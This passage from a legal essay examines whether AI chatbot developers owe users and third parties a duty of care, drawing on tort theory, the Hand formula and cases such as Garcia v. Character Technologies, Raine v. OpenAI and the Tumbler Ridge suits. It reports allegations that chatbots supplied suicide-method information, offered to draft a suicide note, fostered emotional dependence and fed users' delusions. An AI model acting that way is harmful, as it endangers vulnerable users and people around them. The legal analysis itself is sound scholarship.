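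Hong Wu of Oxford University bases such a duty on care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that begins with dependence and relationships. Wu's article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), is about chatbots that give emotional support over long periods. EU law treats people as holders of rights and chatbots as products, and Wu argues that neither approach suits harm that grows out of a relationship. In Wu's view, a "relational duty of care" arises when a user is in serious need, whether or not anyone agreed to it, though the chatbot's operator does not have a doctor's duty of care. Several companies share the relational duty in layers, starting with the application's operator, which is closest to the user. Wu proposes that courts use the duty to help interpret existing EU rights and product-safety standards.

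Need alone can't create a legal duty, since a lonely person's neighbours aren't legally required to befriend him. Weinrib holds that private law can't require love or generosity from strangers. The best response is that the operator is not a stranger in the relevant sense, because it sold the man a simulation of care and encouraged him to rely on it.

### A tiny risk to millions of people

Suppose a chatbot exposes each of its 50 million users to a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury every year. About 50 users a year will be injured, and nobody can say in advance which ones. A £10 million safety measure would prevent all these injuries, which cost £1 million each.

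For an economist this is easy. The measure saves £50 million, so the developer should pay for it.

This case is harder to explain through corrective justice. The developer can owe all the users a duty, but it is hard to show that it was careless towards any of them, because each faced a risk smaller than many that people accept every day. The danger looks serious only when someone adds up the risks to all the users, and Weinrib's first step rules out reasoning across separate transactions. A strict follower of Weinrib might have to say that the developer wronged none of the 50 people who were injured. To avoid this, one could look at the developer's single decision to release the chatbot without the safety measure, but that decision is reckless only because of its effect on so many people.

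On both Ripstein's view and Hurd's, the other 49,999,950 users have no complaint, because a risk that never materialises does not wrong them. Intervening before the injuries happen will therefore probably require a regulator to enforce an undirected duty.

Fletcher's theory might or might not require compensation, depending on whether a one-in-a-million risk counts as part of the ordinary background of life. Keating's approach handles the case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would make a business pay for the injuries characteristic of its activities, even if it could have prevented them only by shutting down. The £50 million loss comes to £1 each when spread over all the users, and it is hard to see why 50 people should bear all of it so that everyone else can save a pound.

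### A user who becomes dependent

Now suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year. It never gives him false or dangerous advice, but he gradually stops seeing his friends and feels unable to give it up. The company designed the chatbot to keep people talking, and it succeeded.

The usual economic case for liability is weaker here because the man and the company have a contract. If he knew what he was getting, the price may reflect it. But he could not have predicted how he would feel a year later, while the company may have had data on thousands of users like him.

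Under Ripstein's theory, the man has to show that the company damaged his means. Since these include his mental capacities, he might argue that he has lost some of his ability to choose how to live. The company would answer that he chose to talk to the chatbot every night. Civil recourse may not help him in practice, because only he can bring the claim and he may be too fond of the chatbot to want to sue.

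Balkin's duty of loyalty fits more naturally, because the company kept the man talking for its own benefit and at his expense, though Khan and Pozen doubted that a fiduciary duty could fix this kind of conflict. Wu's argument fits best, because it doesn't require the man to have been vulnerable when he signed up. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop through use and which lawmakers can't fully specify in advance.

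Other scholars would start from existing law. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) summarises the work of Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who would treat a design that makes people dependent as a product defect. The company could then hardly defend itself by saying that the chatbot worked as designed. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes law professor Clare Huntington's proposal to adapt ideas of vulnerability and care from family law.

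All of them have to explain how this man differs from someone who plays chess every night and neglects his friends. One difference is that a chatbot, unlike a chess set, responds to its user's loneliness. Its operator can look for signs that a particular user is in trouble and change how the chatbot responds to him, which makes a duty to do so at least plausible. But the operator would have to monitor conversations that he probably thinks of as private.

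## When do courts find that an AI company owes a duty of care?

To decide whether a company owed someone a duty of care, judges generally start from the kind of harm the person suffered and whether the company helped cause it or merely failed to prevent it, rather than from a moral theory. A duty is usually easy to establish if the company's conduct contributed to a bodily injury. It is much harder to establish if the person suffered only financial loss or emotional distress, or claims that the company should have protected them from someone else.

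### Bodily injury

Tort law varies by state in America, but judges in many states consult the Restatements, summaries of the common law written by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 7 of the Third Restatement's volumes on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. A judge can make an exception for a class of cases if she can name a principle or policy that justifies it. She should not deny the duty merely because the accident in the case was hard to foresee, since foreseeability bears on whether the defendant breached the duty, which the jury normally decides.

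California reaches a similar result. Its civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the leading case, *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), concerned a bathroom tap. James Rowland was visiting Nancy Christian's flat in San Francisco when the tap's cracked porcelain handle broke and severed nerves and tendons in his hand. She had told her landlord about the crack but had not warned her guest. Under the old rules, a visitor's protection depended on whether he was a customer, a guest or a trespasser. The state's supreme court dropped those categories in favour of ordinary care for everyone, and listed the considerations that could justify an exception:

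- how foreseeable the harm was;
- how certain it is that the claimant suffered an injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury;
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
- whether liability would help prevent future harm;
- what burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community;
- whether insurance is available, and at what cost.

California's judges use this list to decide whether to remove a duty that already exists, so it isn't a test that every claimant has to pass. They apply it to a category of conduct rather than to one accident. In a chatbot case, a judge would ask whether companies that offer chatbots to the public should be excused from ordinary care towards their users. The companies could point to the burden on a useful product, and to the user's own decisions, which come between the chatbot's words and the injury, but they would be asking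 for a very broad exemption.

English judges start from precedent. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court rejected the view, long held by many lawyers, that *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) set a three-part test for every claim. Under that test, the harm had to be foreseeable, the parties had to be in a relationship of "proximity", and a duty had to be "fair, just and reasonable". Police officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer had knocked over a passer-by, Elizabeth Robinson, in the struggle. The Court of Appeal ruled against her, partly because it did not think a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal should not have considered that question, because precedent already establishes that people, including the police, must take care not to injure others by their own actions. A judge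 needs to consider whether a duty would be fair only in a new kind of case, and even then reasons by analogy with decided cases.

Someone injured by an AI product in England can therefore rely on established categories such as the manufacturer's duty in the ginger-beer case. English courts have also dealt with dangerous words before, which matters if the company argues that software that only produces words is something new. In the 1960s the Court of Appeal held an architect liable when a wall he had agreed could stay up on a demolition site fell on a workman.

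### Money and distress

Courts are more cautious about financial loss than about physical harm because one mistake can cost so many people money. Anybody might rely on a wrong figure in a company's accounts, for example. Cardozo, the judge in the Buick case, warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Caparo's own claim was of this kind. It had bought shares in an electronics firm whose audited accounts showed a profit, and alleged that they should have shown a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because they had prepared their report to help shareholders supervise the directors, not to help anyone choose investments. California's supreme court ruled similarly in 2019, after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles and local businesses lost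 their customers. It held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty to prevent purely economic losses.

Courts also limit who can sue, as a recent social media case shows. Four school districts sued Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health. In November 2026, a California appeals court agreed with a lower court that the districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts' losses were an indirect result of the harm to the children, who can sue for themselves.

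The main exception is for advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances, relied on a favourable answer and lost money when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that someone who gives information can owe a duty if he assumes responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility.

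A tribunal in British Columbia applied the same idea to a chatbot in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care because he was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is unusual among AI cases because the tribunal found both duty and breach after a hearing.

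English law normally allows a claim for emotional harm only if the claimant has a recognised psychiatric illness, so grief or distress is not enough. Claimants who become ill because of what happened to somebody else must meet further conditions. The Third Restatement allows a claim for serious emotional harm if the defendant's carelessness put the claimant in immediate physical danger, or if it occurred in a kind of activity or relationship where carelessness is especially likely to cause such harm. Courts have included the handling of a relative's body among these activities. The man who became dependent on a companion chatbot might argue that selling companionship belongs there too, but courts have recognised few such categories and would have to add this one.

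### The two residents

In California, the general rule for physical harm would cover the woman who became ill after halving her insulin. The defendants might cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But the publisher had printed somebody else's work for general readers, whereas the council's chatbot wrote an answer for one woman who had just mentioned her blood sugar. In England, she could compare herself to the workman under the wall. She would probably find breach and causation harder to prove than duty.

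The man who missed out on housing support has his best claim against the council, which invited residents to ask about its own services and could expect them to rely on the answers. He also told the chatbot about his circumstances, so he resembles a client taking advice more than an investor reading published accounts. His claim against the developer is much weaker, because the developer had no dealings with him and may not have known that the council existed.

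A notice telling residents to confirm answers with an official would weaken his claim. It might show that the council never accepted responsibility, or that he should not have relied on the chatbot without checking. But under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a notice excluding liability for negligence that causes financial loss works only if it is reasonable. A small warning beneath a definite answer about his own rent might not be reasonable.

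### The ruling in Garcia

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, an American judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

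In slides that quote the company's motion, George Mason University (2026) shows Character.AI comparing the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. The company also argued that Garcia had not alleged any duty the law recognises. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway disagreed and let the negligence, wrongful-death and product-liability claims continue. She found that the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the chatbot and were in a position to control it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This is close to Florida's ordinary test, under which people who create a foreseeable "zone of risk" owe a duty to those within it. (She also kept Google in the case because of its alleged part in building the technology.)

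Conway rejected Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, concluding that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She made no finding on whether the companies had been careless or had caused Sewell's death. They settled with Garcia in January 2026, and Mondaq notes that the court never reached the merits.

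The ruling is therefore useful to later claimants, though it does not bind other judges. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks that such intermediate wins may give plaintiffs false hope about how such litigation will end. He is right that surviving a motion to dismiss is a low bar, but the bar is higher on duty. Duty is a question of law, so Conway had to decide whether these facts, if true, would give rise to one.

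### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might find, and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI designed the model, GPT-4o, to encourage emotional dependence, and that the company cut short safety testing to beat competitors. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

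Adam's parents are suing over a death, so the restrictions on claims for emotional harm do not block their case. A more likely obstacle is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which a young man killed himself after receiving counselling from pastors. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist, but California's supreme court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. OpenAI could argue that the same is true of a chatbot. The Raines would reply that nobody accused the pastors of telling the young man how to kill himself. If ChatGPT's answers made Adam's death more likely, the ordinary duty applies because OpenAI contributed to the risk, but *Nally* is a serious problem for the Raines if ChatGPT only failed to get him help.

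The Raines are suing in both negligence and strict product liability. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that American courts have typically treated software as a service, not a product. Negligence may therefore matter more than the title of the litigation suggests.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of the twelve cases, five of which involved deaths. The people who died were between 16 and 48 years old,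 and only two were minors. Their ages could matter if a court bases the duty of care on the vulnerability of children.

The litigation has since grown. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that at a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to at least 50. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither the hearing nor the appointment decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that families, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

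Another pair of cases arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg's estate then sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case because it was so similar to the state one.

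Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as reasoning that the risk of ChatGPT leading a deluded user to harm himself "may not be the same risk" as the danger to his mother. The ruling concerned which court should hear which claims, so it did not find a duty. But the distinction resembles the one that defeated Helen Palsgraf's claim in the railway platform case. A company can know that its product endangers some users without having reason to foresee a danger to their relatives, and Adams's estate has to establish a duty to a woman who, as far as the claim shows, was not the one using the chatbot.

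State governments have also sued OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly allege OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Texas also sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, in breach of consumer-protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

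These allegations are as untested as the families'. The states do have one advantage, because a claim of deceiving consumers does not depend on a duty of care to a particular injured person. They can rely on what OpenAI said about its product without resolving the hard questions about suicide and third parties. For the same reason, a win for the states may not establish whether OpenAI owed a duty of care to a bereaved family.

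### Speech, Section 230 and misuse

AI companies have three main arguments for defeating or narrowing these claims even if the ordinary rules point to a duty.

The First Amendment to the US constitution limits liability for speech, and courts have used it to protect artists and publishers. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a claim against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself while listening to his records. Character.AI argued that a chatbot's output deserves the same protection, partly because users have a right to receive it. Judge Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, at least at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticises her analysis as cursory on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project overstated the ruling when they summarised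 it as a finding that the output is not protected, since Conway left that question open.

The First Amendment probably protects some chatbot output, since people use chatbots to discuss politics and religion, but speech can still give rise to a duty. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to reach him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. California's supreme court held that the station owed the driver a duty and that the First Amendment did not excuse it. The station had urged its listeners to hurry, whereas Osbourne had sung to nobody in particular. A chatbot that answers a user's question about how to carry out a plan seems closer to the station, and unlike the station, it has received the details of that user's plan.

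Claimants can also avoid much of the problem by challenging a product's design, because such complaints do not depend on the ideas a chatbot expressed. For example, they might complain that the chatbot never ends a dangerous conversation or that the company does not check users' ages.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why a social network is not usually liable for a user's defamatory post. This protection is harder for an AI company to claim because nobody else wrote the chatbot's answer. Section 230 does not protect a service that is responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and a developer that trains a model to converse in a particular way seems at least partly responsible for its answers. The company could argue that the model only rearranges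 other people's text, or that the user's prompt determined the result. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's case.

Even social media companies, whose users write most of the content, have struggled to use Section 230 as a defence. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not "products" but allowed claims that the companies had negligently harmed young users. She found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred those claims. She later rejected the Section 230 argument again and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

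A user's misuse of a product does not normally remove the company's duty of care, because a company has to take care over misuse it can foresee. OpenAI said in *Raine* that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. Those terms may still reduce its share of the blame or persuade a jury that it acted reasonably. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It published that figure six months after Adam Raine's death, so his family would still need to show what OpenAI knew or should have known before he died. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could very likely have foreseen that some of them would be suicidal.

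### When a company must protect people from someone else

Some claimants argue that a company should have intervened once it learned that a user was dangerous. Their claims depend on an affirmative duty, a duty to act to protect someone. Negligence law imposes no general duty to rescue, so the claimant must first show a special relationship or some other recognised reason for a duty, as California's supreme court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The *Rowland* considerations can then limit that duty but cannot create it.

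*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) recognised one such relationship. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, then released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

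California's supreme court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or calling the police. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to support this duty, even though the victim had never met the therapist. The majority rejected the objection that patients need confidentiality, reasoning that the protection of confidentiality ends when the public is in danger.

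Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if freed, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because he had not threatened a particular person. California's legislature then limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and protected therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Other states took different approaches. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence and have little control over outpatients.

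A California case from April 2026 resembles *Tarasoff* more closely than most. A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May. The potential victim was identifiable and had come forward herself, and locking an account is a small burden for OpenAI. But the temporary order only keeps things as they are until the court can hear the arguments, and does not establish that OpenAI owed her a duty.

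### Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at a school before killing herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it had banned her ChatGPT account over concerning use and that she had evaded the ban by opening a second one. OpenAI did not tell the police before the attack. It said afterwards that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

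Seven families sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April, alleging that its systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the product it gave the shooter was dangerously defective (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people who were at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's government sued later that month, arguing that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

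OpenAI first argued in court that the victims' claims belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the case raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun laws. The choice of court matters to both sides because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and have their own test for affirmative duties. In a 2006 case about a drunk driver who had left a private party, Canada's supreme court held that the hosts owed no duty of care to the people he injured. It suggested that a duty is more likely for someone who creates or controls a risk, or who runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public. OpenAI is more like a business serving drinks than a private host, which could help the families even if they have to sue in Canada.

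In California, the families could argue for a duty in several ways. One is that OpenAI's relationship with a user is like a therapist's with a patient, since people tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else. But OpenAI does not examine or treat its users, and it would ask the families to show that the shooter had threatened an identifiable person. If her messages described violence without identifying a target, *Thompson* supports OpenAI's position.

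They could also argue that OpenAI took on the job of protecting the public when it set up a team to look for violent users. American law recognises duties that people undertake voluntarily, but the claimant must usually show that the defendant's carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the defendant's help. The people at the school had probably never heard of OpenAI's safety team, and banning an account does not obviously make its owner more dangerous.

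The product defect claim may be the most promising because it does not require an affirmative duty. If ChatGPT's answers encouraged the shooter or helped her plan, then OpenAI contributed to the danger, and the ordinary duty of care for physical harm could apply. The families would have to prove what answers ChatGPT gave her and that they made a difference. The fact that OpenAI had noticed her would then be evidence that the harm was foreseeable, rather than the whole basis of the claim.

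According to OpenAI, the Florida State University case lacks that evidence. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at the university in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, saying it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has answered that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

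Florida courts have been reluctant to follow *Tarasoff*, which makes a pure failure-to-warn claim difficult for the plaintiff. Her allegation that ChatGPT took part in the planning is stronger, and she can cite Judge Conway's reasoning in *Garcia*, which also applied Florida law. But *Garcia* concerned harm to a user, Sewell Setzer, while her husband was a bystander whom a user chose to kill. A judge could accept that releasing a chatbot creates a foreseeable risk to its users and still hesitate to extend the duty to everyone they might attack.

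### The privacy argument

A broad duty to report dangerous users would mean searching many private conversations for very few threats. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning a shooting, and an excellent detection system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 other users. It would produce about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 560 would be correct. The people wrongly flagged might include novelists, frightened teenagers and people describing violence they had suffered. A visit from armed police can put them in danger, especially in countries where the police are themselves a threat to the public.

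People might also stop confiding in chatbots, or move to ones that nobody monitors. Justice William Clark made a similar objection in his dissent in *Tarasoff*, arguing that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold back, and that more violence would follow. The economist Griffin Edwards found some support for this in a 2014 study that compared American states over time. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. That effect is surprisingly large, given how few killers are likely to have told a therapist beforehand, and other differences between the states may explain some of it. It is also unclear how much is lost if violent users stop confiding in a chatbot, since it may not have been treating them.

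The argument is much less persuasive against a narrow duty. Staff can review the flags before anyone calls the police, and a court could limit the duty to cases where they find a serious and credible threat. American privacy law already allows online providers to give the police a user's messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had already reviewed the account and decided to ban it, so most of the intrusion on the user's privacy had happened by the time it decided not to call the police.

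A company could avoid a narrow duty by not looking for violent users. Federal law creates the same risk with child sexual abuse material, because online providers must report it when they find it but have no general obligation to search for it. Many search anyway, partly because they do not want the material on their services. An AI company might have less reason to look for violent users if each one it found could lead to a lawsuit.

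## What does reasonable care require of an AI developer?

A developer that owes people a duty of care must take reasonable care, but it does not have to prevent every injury. A jury usually decides whether the developer's care was reasonable. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes California's standard instruction, which tells jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation but gives them no formula or list of precautions.

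The standard of care is the same for everyone who does the same kind of work. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that a hobbyist who trains models could not plead ignorance of a common technique. But even a large company would not have to adopt new research before the field had accepted it.

### The Hand formula

Judges and economists often explain reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, nearby tugs could probably have saved her. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the seriousness of the injury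 if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P × L. Hand put no numbers on these, but he concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so economists apply the formula at the margin. A developer is careless to omit a precaution if:

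cost of the precaution < (chance of harm without it − chance with it) × size of the harm

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.4%. It prevents an average of $3 million of harm a year (0.6% × $500 million), so a developer that leaves it out is careless. Now suppose a second safeguard would cost $1.5 million a year and cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.2%. It would prevent an average of only $1 million of harm a year, so the developer may reasonably do without it. Someone who compared its cost with the whole remaining risk of $2 million a year would wrongly conclude that the developer had to buy it.

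The burden of a precaution includes losses to users as well as the developer's spending. If a filter blocks dangerous chemistry questions but also stops students from getting help with their homework, the students' loss is part of that burden.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The $2 million safeguard is worth buying only if it cuts the yearly chance of harm by at least 0.4 percentage points. A carmaker can estimate such a figure from crash records, but an AI developer may have to estimate it for an accident that has never happened, involving a model that did not exist a year earlier. If one expert thinks the safeguard would cut the chance by 0.6 points and another thinks 0.06, they will disagree about whether the developer was careless to skip it, and a jury may have no good way to choose between them.

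Catastrophic harms make the problem worse. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing between three sets of safety measures against a $200 billion catastrophe, which has a 2% chance of happening if the developer does nothing. Applying the marginal formula to his figures gives:

| Measures | Total cost | Remaining chance | Extra cost | Extra harm avoided on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
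| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

The developer should clearly pay for the comprehensive measures. But if all the probabilities were a thousand times smaller, even the basic measures would cost $10 million and avoid only $2 million of expected harm. Well-informed people disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of a thousand or more. The formula can also justify almost any precaution if the possible harm is big enough. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion loss would justify spending up to $100 million to prevent it, although nobody could check whether the chance was one in a million or one in a billion.

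The formula still works when a precaution is cheap. An alarm system that costs $100,000 a year is worth buying if it cuts the chance of a $500 million harm by at least 0.02 percentage points. A developer that does not know how dangerous its model is also has a reason to find out before releasing it. Jurors can therefore consider whether the developer tested for the danger, followed up warnings and was prepared to stop. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts also treat the safeguards built into an AI system as a proxy for the care its makers took. That seems sensible for a product on the market, but it could mislead a court about an experimental model, whose developer may rely on a sealed test environment instead.

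### Industry custom

A developer may not be able to defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them. He wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required," because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

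American courts apply the same reasoning in negligence cases. A company that falls below industry custom will struggle to show that it was careful, but one that follows custom may still be found negligent.

Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers, unlike most defendants, by the customs of their profession. Where a profession has several respectable schools of thought, a practitioner may follow any of them. Choi suggests that this standard might suit AI developers, because their methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are reasonable. For example, the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk leaves the choice of safety measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". Developers would still have to explain their customs in court and be liable for practices that nobody in the field defends.

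Choi is more hesitant in a longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024). It argues that an occupation deserves the professional standard if its members have to use subjective judgment, their mistakes can do serious damage and society depends on their services. Developers use such judgment when they choose training data, a learning method and the settings for a training run. But Choi doubted that AI was yet an essential service, and concluded that strict liability was the best rule for the time being. He proposed that courts eventually apply professional custom to contested technical judgments and ordinary reasonable care to matters on which experts agree. His reason for starting with strict liability has weakened since 2024, as more people have come to depend on AI.

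The comparison with medicine is imperfect because doctors are numerous and have little to gain by agreeing to leave out a precaution, while only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, and they compete with one another. If all of them skip an expensive test, a court that judges them by industry custom would have to accept the omission. Courts could compromise by deferring to custom on questions such as how to tune a model, while letting jurors decide whether someone should have been monitoring the alarms.

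### A company's own safety policy

Many AI companies publish policies that describe how they will test their models and when they will stop. If a company breaks its own policy and someone gets hurt, the injured person will want the jury to see that policy.

American courts usually let jurors consider a company's own safety policy as evidence, but they do not let the policy define reasonable care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store. The trial judge told jurors that they could treat Wal-Mart's rules on spills as evidence of what the company recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's supreme court ordered a new trial because a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires and should not be worse off for doing so, though the jury could still consider the rules. If an AI company's policy requires two engineers to watch a dangerous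 test and only one did, jurors may infer that the company could afford a second engineer and thought one would help.

Even this limited use could make a company wary of writing things down. Ramakrishnan's worry is broader. A developer that investigates a risk creates evidence that it knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. Ford learned how expensive such evidence can be in 1978, when a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over a burning Pinto. The jurors had heard that Ford knew of cheap ways to protect the car's fuel tank and had decided to save the money. (The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.)

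California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they can't go without a policy. A developer with no policy would also look careless beside competitors that had one. Developers are more likely to write a vague policy that promises "appropriate" steps, or to avoid running a test whose result might be embarrassing. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone after failing to look for the danger. Lawmakers could also reward good testing with a safe harbour or a presumption of care.

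### Selbst's doubts about negligence

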